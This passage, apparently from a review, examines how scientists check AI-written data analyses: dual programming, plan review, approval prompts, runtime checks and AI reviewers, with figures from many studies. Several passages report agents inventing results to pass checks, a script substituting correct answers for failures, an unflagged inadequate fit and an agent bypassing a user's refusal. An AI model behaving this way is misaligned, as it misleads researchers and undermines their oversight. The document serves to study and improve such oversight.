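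The comparison catches wrong formulas and settings, but it misses any error in the table both programs use, including swapped labels. It also has little value if the agent's script just calls DESeq2, as many would. The two results would then match even if the agent had set up the wrong comparison and the biologist had copied its settings. For a new kind of analysis, there may be no established tool to compare with.

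### What a passed check is worth

All these checks can miss errors, and most can raise false alarms, so a pass makes an error less likely without ruling it out. Let *p* be the chance that a script has a serious error before the check, *d* the share of such errors that the check detects, and *f* the share of correct scripts that it wrongly rejects. The chance that a script is wrong after passing is

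*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose *p* = 0.3, *d* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.05. These values are illustrative, though a 30% error rate lies between the share of silent errors in Park and colleagues' full-length runs (13%) and in the results DS-STAR delivered (42%). Of 1,000 scripts, 300 are wrong, and 180 of those pass. Of the 700 correct scripts, 665 pass. So 180 of the 845 scripts that pass, or 21%, are wrong.

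A second check with the same rates lowers this figure from 21% to 15% if it is independent of the first, meaning that it catches 40% of the errors the first one missed. If it repeats the first, it passes the same 845 scripts and the figure stays at 21%. A hundred shuffles are therefore closer to one check than to a hundred, because a script that reverses the direction of every effect would pass them all. Real checks usually fall between these extremes, since the first tends to remove the easy errors. Even if the checks were fully independent, it would take five in total to bring the figure below 5%, and 23% of the correct scripts would fail at least one.

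The formula leaves out the work that false alarms create for users. Li and Hai compared their tests with a cruder method, which flags a model if its answer changes too little when an input changes drastically. On a mixed set of models, the crude method caught 78.8% of the errors but also rejected 56.7% of the correct models, while Li and Hai's tests caught 47.7% and rejected none. With *p* = 0.3, a model that passes would be wrong 17% of the time with the crude method and 18% with Li and Hai's tests. A pass is almost equally reassuring with either method, but users of the crude method would have to look for errors in more than half of their correct models.

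The detection rates for most of the tests in the gene example are unknown. Ron et al. and Li and Hai planted or counted errors in a launch program and in word problems, where the right behaviour is exactly defined. Neither they nor Rewolinski et al. measured what share of the errors in ordinary AI-written data analyses a biologist's controls would catch.

### Writing the analysis twice

Clinical trial teams often use a more expensive check called independent or double programming. A second programmer writes the analysis again from the written specification, without seeing the first program, and the team investigates any difference between the outputs. Neither programmer has to read the other's code unless the outputs differ.

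An error goes undetected only if both programs contain it. Zheng's *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation* models the chance of this with a Poisson process, a standard model of random events. As a simpler example, suppose an analysis has 50 steps and each programmer has a 2% chance of getting any given step wrong. A single program then has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, but the chance that both programmers make an error at the same step is only about 2%.

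That calculation assumes that the two programmers make mistakes independently. If an unclear specification leads both to the same misreading at 0.5% of steps, the chance of at least one shared error rises to 22%. Shared misunderstandings can therefore matter more than ordinary slips.

Agents greatly reduce the work of writing the second program. *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes a framework at the drug company Merck in which separate instances of an agent write the checking programs directly from the specification. Separate instances can't copy each other's code, but if they run on the same model, they may still make the same mistakes, as the Moorfields agent did with its cohort.

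*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail together. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted 224 programming problems in five languages. A single program that had passed three basic tests was fully correct 88% of the time. Taking the majority answer of five such programs raised this to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24%. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference, so asking the same agent to "try a different approach" is unlikely to help much.

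Using different models helps more, but they still make many of the same mistakes. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, so comparing their outputs would probably have revealed nothing. Taking the majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But a single very bad program caused more than half of the failures, and without it, the average before voting would have been about 173.

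A second version is therefore most useful if a different company's model, or better still a person, writes it from the specification without seeing the first script. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes a system for trial data that divides the work this way, with OpenAI's ChatGPT doing the analysis and Anthropic's Claude validating it. A person still needs to read the specification, because both models will follow any mistake in it.

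Two versions can disagree without either being wrong, as Gao and Xiao's trading-volume analyses showed. The biologist can often find the cause of a disagreement without reading code by asking both agents for the number of samples and genes, and a few genes' values, after each step. The agents made different choices at the first step where these numbers differ, and she can then decide which choice she would have made.

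## Reviewing plans and approving steps

A biologist who traces a disagreement between two agents is reviewing their choices after the code has run. She could review them before any code runs if the agents had to write them down in a form she can read, such as an analysis plan, a list of assumptions or a diagram of how the data move through the analysis. An agent can also describe a finished script in plain language for her to review instead of the code.

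A plan for the absorption spectrum might include the line "straight baseline from 490 to 610 nanometres". A materials scientist can judge this without knowing Python. But the agent narrowed the range only after a fit had failed, so a plan written before then would have shown a sensible range while the script used a harmful one.

### Plan-first operation at a particle accelerator

Most agents choose one action at a time. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which the agent writes a complete plan before it calls any tool.

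The model first condenses the conversation into a specification, a short statement of the goal and its constraints. It then selects the relevant tools from those available and writes a plan that lists each step's tool, input and output, so a reader can see which earlier results each step depends on. In planning mode, which is optional, the system waits for the operator to approve, edit or reject individual steps before it carries them out. It can stop again to show generated code before running it.

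In a tutorial example, a user asks which turbines at a wind farm have underperformed over the past two weeks. The agent plans six steps: work out the dates, fetch the turbine readings, fetch the wind speeds, look up performance standards, analyse the turbines and write a report. A wind engineer can check much of this. She can see that the system retrieves 336 wind measurements, one for each hour of the two weeks, and 1,680 turbine readings, which would fit hourly data from five turbines. She can also see that it recommends maintenance below 75% efficiency, and object if she thinks that threshold is too strict.

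The entry for the analysis step is much vaguer. It lists only planning the analysis, writing Python code and running it. It doesn't define efficiency, which could mean a turbine's output relative to its maximum or relative to what the wind allowed at that hour, and the two definitions could rank the turbines differently. The model writes a more detailed plan during this step, and a developer could show that plan to the engineer too.

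The Advanced Light Source uses Osprey in its control room, where losing the beam usually stops dozens of experiments for at least 30 minutes. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) reports a live demonstration there with insertion devices, which are rows of magnets with an adjustable gap that make the electron beam emit X-rays. A user asked the assistant to look up the widest and narrowest gaps of the past three days, then move each device from one to the other and back while measuring the height of the beam. The request specified 30 gap settings, a five-second wait after each move and five measurements per setting. The aim was to see whether the beam's height depended on the direction of movement, an effect called hysteresis.

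The facility had configured the assistant to require an operator's approval for any write access to the control system. The assistant found the control channels, retrieved the old gap values, wrote and ran the measurement script, and plotted the results. They showed no significant hysteresis, as expected. The measurements took about an hour. Hellert and colleagues estimate that preparation took a few minutes instead of the several hours an expert would normally need.

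That time saving is the only benefit the paper quantifies, and it comes from one task. The paper doesn't report how often the assistant's plans were wrong, how often operators edited or rejected them, or whether operators would notice a planted error. The expected plot is weak evidence that every step was right, because it would also have shown no hysteresis if the script had read a channel that didn't respond to the gap.

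### When the code departs from the plan

A plan is only text in the model's input unless software enforces it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix bugs in real software. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and test the fix. They scored each run's compliance as

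(*C* × *O* × *F*)^(1/3)

where *C* is the share of planned phases that occurred, *O* is the share that occurred in the right order, and *F* falls below 1 if the agent added phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has *C* = 0.5, *O* = 0.5 and *F* = 1, for a score of 0.63.

Some models followed the plan more closely than others. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug, and DeepSeek-V3 often left out phases or changed their order. Repeating the plan to the agents every five steps reduced these violations and helped them fix more bugs. Agents did worse with a bad plan than with no plan, so a user who approves a plan without understanding it may make the result worse. The models in this study are no longer current, and newer ones may follow plans more closely.

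The score is also too lenient for a scientific analysis because it records only whether each phase took place. In the Moorfields eye study, where the two best plans led to the worst results, the agent attempted the planned type of model but set up the model's variables incorrectly.

Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, gave agents written specifications for particle-physics analyses and found a departure from one that would be very hard to see in a plot. The specification asked for a histogram of the masses of candidate top quarks, with an axis from 100 to 250 gigaelectronvolts (a unit of particle mass). In nine of ten runs with the small open model Qwen3-14B, the script also discarded every event outside that range, leaving 1,205 events instead of 1,777. The larger Qwen3-32B made the same mistake in all ten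 runs. The requested histogram would look the same either way, because it shows only masses within the range, but every other result would be missing about a third of the events.

Hammad and Nojiri then wrote a clearer specification, and in ten runs with the larger model none of the errors they had targeted came back. For the mass range, however, they had changed the request to match the code by explicitly asking for the cut. Another error gives better evidence that the clearer specification helped. The original scripts often used the most energetic jet of a certain type when the specification asked for the one closest to a lepton (an electron or muon). Once the specification defined the closest jet, both models got it right, but the smaller model now used a wrong threshold for muons in all ten runs.

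Agents can help users write clearer specifications by asking questions first. Hammad and Nojiri had Qwen3-32B raise up to three ambiguities per specification and offer two interpretations of each. Of its 208 questions, 47 concerned choices that were open, 11 were useful cautions about the physics, 143 concerned points the specification had already settled, and seven offered baseless alternatives. A user would have to read three or four questions for each one worth answering, and might soon stop reading them carefully.

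Developers can remove much of the mismatch between plan and code by building plans from existing tools. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (2026) describes an agent for ParaView, a program that displays simulation results. The agent's plan is an ordered list of named tools with their settings, and the system runs those tools without generating a new script. A wrong setting would still give a wrong result, but the user could see the setting in the plan. However, the agent can do only what someone has already built a tool for.

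When an agent writes a script freely, a user can at least require it to check with her before changing anything she approved. The materials scientist would then learn that the fit had failed and that the agent was proposing a narrower range.

### Explanations written from the finished code

A description of the finished script can include repairs that could not be foreseen at the planning stage. But it can mislead in other ways, because the model may describe the code incorrectly or leave out the part that matters.

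In Hammad and Nojiri's system, a separate agent goes through the specification item by item and describes how the script implements each one, with line numbers. They checked 1,303 items from 50 runs with Qwen3-14B and found problems in about 3%. They graded descriptions of numerical cut-offs separately, and only 49 of 90 were complete. In all ten runs of one analysis, the agent described two objects that the script never defined. Qwen3-32B's descriptions of the same scripts did not include those objects.

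None of the descriptions in the nine affected runs revealed the unrequested mass cut, probably because they followed the specification item by item and the cut was not in it. A user should therefore ask for a list of everything in the script that removes or changes data, including anything she did not request.

Software can also produce the description by fixed rules. *Dango* (2025) presents a data-cleaning tool that translates its scripts into numbered steps this way, and users can edit a step to change the script. Fixed rules can't add a step that isn't in the script, but they cover only operations for which someone has written a rule. Among users of a version that gave only a plain-language summary, 47% agreed that it helped them understand the script.

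An accurate description helps only if the reader can use it to find errors. The non-programmers in Virk and Liu's study had accurate descriptions but often judged the general idea and overlooked the details. One marketing associate thought that comparing two models on two sets of data "seemed to be a productive idea" and saw no obvious deficiencies. Others raised false objections. For example, a real-estate manager wanted to use more of the data for testing a model than for training it, which is usually bad practice.

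*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) reports that participants largely ignored the summaries that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot gave of its edits, even when their code produced no output.

Reviewing an analysis in pieces may work better. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built Pista, an agent that stops after each important step, explains it and highlights the affected cells. They compared it with an ordinary agent in a study of 16 people and report that users caught errors they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet. They cite earlier work by He and colleagues, in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled users, as a reason for people to check each step as well as the plan.

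*Flowco* (2025) replaces the text with a diagram. Each box is one step of the analysis, and the user can edit it at different levels of detail or attach checks to it. Twelve data science students used it successfully and preferred it to ChatGPT, but their preference doesn't show that they would find more errors with it. It is still unclear whether any of these formats lets people who cannot program find errors reliably.

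The best format probably depends on the reader. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that experienced developers like to inspect the code, while novices may rely more on explanations and visible results. For the absorption spectrum, a programmer could get the lines of code that set the baseline, and a spectroscopist who doesn't program could get the raw spectrum with the baseline drawn on it.

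### Approval prompts

Many agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. These approval prompts are meant to stop harmful actions, but they are a poor way to review an analysis. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. If the command runs a Python script, the user approves everything in that script. The materials scientist would learn nothing about her baseline from such a prompt, even if she read it carefully.

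*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 99% of commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

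In a more informative experiment from the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm, which replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if approval becomes a habit. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful with their own data.

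Other studies found similar but less stark results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who decided on each action as it came up approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. Among the first 94 participants, those who instead wrote their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only three of 16 participants read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

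Refusing an agent's request may not stop it. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The interviewee could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the limit.

Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. This suggests that people will engage with a request for approval if it comes rarely and describes something they care about. The figure doesn't show how many bad plans users catch, because some of the rejections must reflect changes of mind or taste.

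### Choosing when to stop the agent

A user who approves every step has a chance to stop each error before it spreads, but the work quickly becomes tedious. One participant in the study *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Most participants also disliked checking only at the end, when an early mistake could have ruined everything after it.

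A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has *n* steps of *s* minutes each, every step has a small chance *q* of going wrong, and a check takes *c* minutes. If the user checks after every *k* steps and has the agent redo everything from the error onwards, checking and repeated work add about

(*n*/*k*)*c* + *nqs*(*k* + 1)/2

minutes. This is smallest when *k* is close to √(2*c*/*qs*). With 30 one-minute steps, a 2% chance of error per step and two-minute checks, the best interval is about 14 steps. Checking every step adds about 61 minutes and checking only at the end adds about 11. Checking halfway and at the end adds about 9.

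Zhou and colleagues used a more detailed model to decide where to place checks and tested it with 48 people. The intermediate checks cut the time to complete a task by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Both calculations estimate time saved and assume that the user finds the error when she checks. If she misses a silent error at a checkpoint, she approves the step and the agent builds on the error.

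The calculation also assumes that the agent can redo a step. Some steps, such as overwriting the only copy of the raw data or using up a sample, can't be undone, so a person has to approve them beforehand. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then having software block the dangerous ones, allow the harmless ones and send the rest to a person for approval. This greatly reduces the number of prompts, but a step's reversibility is a poor guide to its scientific importance. Excluding 184 eyes from a cohort changes who is in the study, but it would never trigger a prompt because it is easy to undo.

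To protect the findings as well as the files, a system has to stop at choices that affect the result. Pista stops when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that shapes later steps, and it groups the minor operations in between. Sabouri and colleagues chose this level of detail after an earlier version with very small steps interrupted people too often. In the biologist's gene analysis, sensible places to stop would be the final list of samples, the comparison between treated and untreated donors, and the choice of statistical model.

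Laboratories can use milestones for experiments too. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that proposes a whole series of measurements on a single card, which lists the samples it may use, the objective, the maximum number of injections and the measurement method. Nothing can start until a person approves the card. After that, the agent chooses and submits measurements without asking again, and software checks each one against the approved limits. The operator sees the relevant facts together and makes one decision instead of dozens of small ones. She needs to read the objective especially carefully because the agent wrote it from her message. If the agent misunderstood her, every measurement could serve the wrong objective while staying within the limits.

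## Automatic checks and AI reviewers

Once an operator has approved a series of measurements, software can compare every measurement with the approved limits. Analyses can have similar safeguards, such as runtime checks and AI reviewers. A runtime check is a fixed rule that accepts, flags or rejects an operation while the analysis runs. An AI reviewer is a second model or agent that looks for faults in the first one's code or results. Runtime checks treat the same operation the same way every time, but they cover only the problems someone anticipated. AI reviewers can find problems nobody anticipated, but they also miss errors and raise false alarms.

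### How RADAR checks an analysis

In September 2026, Yan and colleagues, who had counted DS-STAR's silent errors, presented RADAR, a system they built to reduce them. Most agents write a script and run it, so other software receives only a block of code. RADAR's agent has to submit its work as operations of eight types, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or querying tables in SQL, a standard database language. For each query, the agent names the input tables and the output table. The software records information such as column names, row counts and the values in any column the agent has inspected, and compares each query with those records before running it.

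An agent selecting the American rows of a table might filter the country column for "United States" when the column holds only "USA" and "Canada". An ordinary database would run this filter and return no rows, and a later step might report a total of zero. RADAR rejects the filter before it runs and gives the agent the column's two actual values.

The rejection is justified only if the list of values is complete. RADAR counts the distinct values in the column, *d*, and treats a list *L* as complete if it has no repeats and

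0 < *d* ≤ *τ* and |*L*| = *d*

where |*L*| is the length of the list and *τ* is the largest number of values the software will list. Here both *d* and |*L*| are 2, so "United States" can't be in the column. A preview of the first 20 rows gives no such guarantee. Those rows might contain only "USA" and "Canada" while row 5,000 contains "United States". Rejecting the filter would then be wrong, and the agent might switch to "USA" and lose the rows it was looking for. RADAR therefore skips this check unless it has the complete list.

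Even with a complete list, the rule checks only that the value exists. If the column contains both "USA" and "United States", a filter for either one passes the check and silently drops the rest of the American rows.

RADAR also requires an agent that combines two tables to specify how their rows match or state explicitly that every combination is intended. This rule stopped the merge that had turned two five-row rankings into a table of 25 rows. When a query returns nothing, RADAR only shows the agent the relevant values and leaves the decision to the agent, because an empty result can be correct.

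### Mechanical and interpretive mistakes

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR on the same 1,054 tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both.

| Outcome | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a silent error | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with nothing usable delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
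| Wrong scope or selection, share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |

These percentages imply that transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, which accounts for roughly 70% of the improvement. Scope errors fell only from about 171 to 161 and make up more than half of the remaining silent errors.

A faulty transformation often leaves signs, such as too many rows or a missing year, that software can find by comparing the output with the input. A scope error is a mismatch between the operation and the scientist's question. If she asked about diagnosis dates and the agent filtered by visit date, a check that the column exists and holds valid dates would still pass.

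A rule can catch an interpretive mistake if someone has written down the right interpretation. For the absorption spectrum, a laboratory could reject any fit whose baseline ends less than three peak widths (3*σ*) from the centre. In the faulty fit, the baseline ended 30 nanometres from the centre and the fitted width would be about 15 nanometres, so the rule would reject it without the materials scientist having to open the script. But someone has to foresee the mistake, and the rule would wrongly reject a spectrum in which a neighbouring peak forces a narrow range.

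The comparison with DS-STAR overstates what the checks achieved, because RADAR also differs in how it finds relevant files and shows their contents to the agent. When Yan and colleagues switched off the checks, along with their feedback and automatic repairs, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. The checks therefore prevented nearly a quarter of the silent errors that would otherwise have occurred. When they kept the checks but gave the agent only basic file information at the start, it made 409 silent errors, about as many as DS-STAR.

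Better software helped more than a better model in this test. On the collection of scientific files, RADAR scored 0.723 with the inexpensive DeepSeek model, while DS-STAR scored 0.530 with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna. Switching RADAR to Luna raised its score only to 0.738. But DS-STAR did better on the easy questions in a collection of financial data, answering 86.1% correctly, compared with 80.6% for RADAR.

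### What an AI reviewer adds to fixed rules

Rules and AI reviewers can complement each other if they miss different errors. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested CrossAudit, a system that uses both. It first applies fixed rules, and then an AI model checks the work for faults. This auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as standard, comes from a different company than the model that wrote the work.

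One rule requires every number in a report to match the file it came from. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or run log, but missed all 25 in which the report, results file and run log contained the same wrong result. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21.

Dong also planted faults in 140 data items. Rules based on the data's documentation flagged 92 of them, the auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. Both therefore flagged the same 45. If they had worked independently, the expected overlap would be

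140 × (92/140) × (65/140) ≈ 43

so the rules and the auditor shared hardly more blind spots than chance would produce. This is much better than the pairs of AI-written programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment, which often failed on exactly the same inputs.

The auditor flagged only 2.9% of the clean data, but it raised many more false alarms on scientific code. It reviewed 81 faulty and 150 correct solutions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written for steps of research problems. In one reading, it flagged 61.7% of the faulty solutions and 19.8% of the correct ones. Over eight readings, it flagged 72.8% of the faulty solutions and 36.0% of the correct ones at least once. The extra readings nearly double the false alarms but make a pass only slightly more reassuring. If 30% of scripts are wrong to begin with, about 17% of those that pass one reading are still wrong, compared with 15% of those that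 pass all eight.

These figures are approximate because some tests in the collection reject correct code, and some of the auditor's objections to code counted as correct were justified. They also depend heavily on how the request is worded. Dong's original wording put the whole research problem first, and with it eight readings flagged 68.7% of the correct solutions. Some objections were only that one step didn't solve the whole problem. A user who wants a script reviewed should therefore state what that script is meant to do.

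Other tools have very different false-alarm rates. *scicode-lint* searches scientific Python code for known kinds of methodological mistakes, using patterns that a language model generated. *scicode-lint* (2026) reports that 62% of the tool's warnings on code from published papers were valid, but only 24% of those it rated critical were. A user who can't read code would struggle to tell which critical warnings are valid. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested how well 12 AI reviewers found planted errors in research papers, and most had false-positive rates below 10%, although checking a paper is a different task from checking its code.

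### Paimon's critic committee

Park and colleagues gave the simulation system Paimon a committee of two GPT-5 critics that review its work throughout a task. Each critic sees the full record of the agent doing the current part, including its instructions, commands and their output. For molecular dynamics simulations, the critics review the script before it runs. For other parts, they review the work when the agent tries to finish.

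Each critic votes Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. Malicious is for an agent that knows it has failed and invents results to get past an automatic check, and one such vote fails the work. One Reject vote sends the work back for revision. Concern votes do the same if they make up more than half of the total, so with two critics, both must vote Concern. Another model summarises the objections so that the agent can correct its work, which counts as failed if it still doesn't pass after two rounds. Unlike a majority vote, these rules let a single critic stop a faulty script without the others agreeing on the error, but they also cause more false alarms.

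Park and colleagues measured the effect by adding the committee to an agent running on GPT-5-mini. For a heat-conduction simulation, the share of correct scripts rose from 72% to 95%. For the copper deposition task, it rose from 19% to 34%, and then to 64% when GPT-5.4 replaced all the models. In the staged version of the battery test, the share of runs that reached the last stage and reported a wrong but believable diffusivity fell from 17.8% to 7.5%.

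In the heat-conduction task, the agent often left out an option that the calculation needs, and a critic helped by noticing that the script didn't match the software manual. The critics had this outside reference to check against, and they also ran on a stronger model than the agent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that such a reference is essential, because a reviewer without one can only check the code against itself.

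The full-length battery runs used the same committee and still produced four silent errors, one of them a final report that didn't mention an inadequate fit. The coordinating agent writes that report, but the committee reviews only the agents that carry out the separate parts of the task. The committee could therefore approve every part of a run without seeing the misleading sentence that the user read.

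### Projects that delegated the review

A few people have had AI both write and review their code and have described the results. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied a healthcare practice's platform for notes, scheduling and payroll. Claude agents wrote the code, and other Claude agents reviewed it without seeing the original conversation. The operator, who had no formal training in software engineering, tried each change in a private copy of the platform before approving it. She was in the same position as a scientist who can judge results but not code, though the project wasn't scientific.

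The operator's own inspection worked well for pages and workflows she could try, but most of the clear failures involved things she couldn't see. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so it would have shown 100% if 90 checks had passed and another 10 had failed to run. In the most damaging incident, a monitor treated long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

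"I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator said. She had agents recreate a known failure and confirm that the test failed. A scientist can check an AI reviewer the same way, by deleting 100 rows from a copy of her data and seeing whether the reviewer notices. Ferris and Bonilla don't count the faults that the reviewing agents found or missed, so their study shows how such supervision can fail but not how often.

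The astronomers Gebran and Bentley (2026) assigned a research project to nine specialised bots running on xAI's Grok, including a coder, a critic and a coordinator. Their paper, *AI Agents as a Research Team*, describes how the bots built a neural network that predicts a star's spectrum from nine inputs, such as its temperature and magnesium content.

The bots caught one important mistake. A test of the network gave an average error of about 0.024. The coder and the critic found that the test had used different scalers from the training. Scalers convert data to the numerical range that a network expects. With the right scalers, the average error on 21,657 simulated spectra was 0.003681. The mistake had made the error look more than six times as large as it was, which may be why the bots investigated. They might have paid less attention to a mistake that made the network look better.

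The bots also noticed that the network's predicted magnesium absorption lines became shallower at the highest magnesium level tested, although adding magnesium to a cool star should usually deepen them. The critic objected to presenting the plot of these predictions as evidence that the network had learned the physics. Nobody established whether the predictions were wrong. The astronomers could have found out by running the program that had produced the training spectra at each magnesium level, but they didn't.

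The review also had gaps. The comparison of five network designs used 256 spectra from the test set, which should have been reserved for the final assessment. Gebran and Bentley acknowledge this but don't say that any bot objected. Their account of the project comes mainly from a summary that the coordinating bot wrote afterwards, so readers can't tell from it how many other mistakes the team missed.

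### Shared blind spots

Like any second check, a second reviewer adds little if it repeats the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. They both miss

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

of the errors. If each misses 40%, two independent reviewers together miss 16%. With a correlation of 0.5 they miss 28%.

A second review by the same model may add less than a review by a different one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some or all of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better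 reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another company, did no better than Claude Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work.

Dong's results suggest the same thing and have the same weakness. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its own scientific code eight times, it caught about 26% of the faulty solutions, compared with 73% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Haiku also flagged half as many correct solutions as Terra, so it may have been more lenient or less capable.

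Different models also share many mistakes. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Mistakes were more alike among more accurate models. If this pattern holds for code review, better AI reviewers will miss fewer errors, but another model will be less likely to catch the errors they do miss.

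Starting the reviewer in a new conversation is an easy way to hide the author's justifications from it, but this made no significant difference in Song's experiment. The score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, was 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one.

The evidence AI reviewers read may matter as much as which models do the reviewing. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) cites a test with 2,880 scenarios in which different models voted on risky proposals. The models approved 62.9% of the proposals when they all read the same evidence, while checks that drew on independent sources approved 22.9%. A shared summary, for example, can mislead every model that relies on it.

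A shared plan can also cause AI reviewers to miss the same error. If the plan for the absorption spectrum wrongly specifies a baseline from 520 to 580 nanometres, five reviewers from five companies can confirm that the script follows it, and the peak height will still be wrong. In *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, Torres (2026) describes a protein-design team that made one agent the reviewer. The reviewer helped but didn't guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

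Unanimous approval from several AI reviewers is weak evidence if they share a model, a summary or a plan. A user can get more from a second review by using a capable model from another company and giving it the raw data and her original question instead of the first agent's account.

### Reading, rerunning and rebuilding

An AI reviewer can check a report by reading only its text, reading the code, rerunning the code or rebuilding the analysis from the raw data. The broadest evidence on the first three comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Schmidgall, Ahmad and colleagues. Maier (2026) summarises the preprint's findings in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about language models, and reviewed each other's work. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

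The agents founded a journal whose referees read only the text of submissions. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. Five of the 11 submissions that did not draw the objection were broken, so the referees' approval was almost no evidence that a submission was sound.

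Reading the code worked better. When the referees were unavailable, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the study. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

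AI reviewers have found similar mismatches in human research by reading the code. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists judge reviews of papers from the Nature journals. It describes a brain-imaging paper that claimed 1,000 random repetitions of a test, but GPT-5.2 read the paper's code and found only 68 fixed ones. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), an AI reviewer of time-series projects found errors that human reviewers had missed, including data in reverse order and a setting of 365 trading days a year for a market that has about 252.

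Running code can show whether a criticism matters. A guest editor in the agents' journal turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Criticisms the referees had labelled major overturned the main conclusion more often (77 of 156) than those labelled minor (24 of 120), but most criticisms did not overturn it.

Rerunning an analysis unchanged is a weaker test, because a script with a mistake will usually repeat it. Recalculating a result from saved files is weaker still. Agents that did this reproduced every claim they tested, but a script that had replaced failures with correct answers would also pass, because its saved files would match its report.

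Rebuilding the analysis means writing new code from the raw data and the scientific question. The table compares what reading, rerunning and rebuilding should catch in several of the situations described so far.

| Fault | Reading the code | Rerunning it | Rebuilding from raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report contains an invented number | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| The paper claims 1,000 random repetitions but the code does 68 | Yes | No | Sometimes, if the results differ |
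| The code uses < where the study's definition requires ≤ | Only with the definition at hand | No | Yes, unless the new code repeats the mistake |
| Someone swapped two samples in the laboratory | No | No | No |

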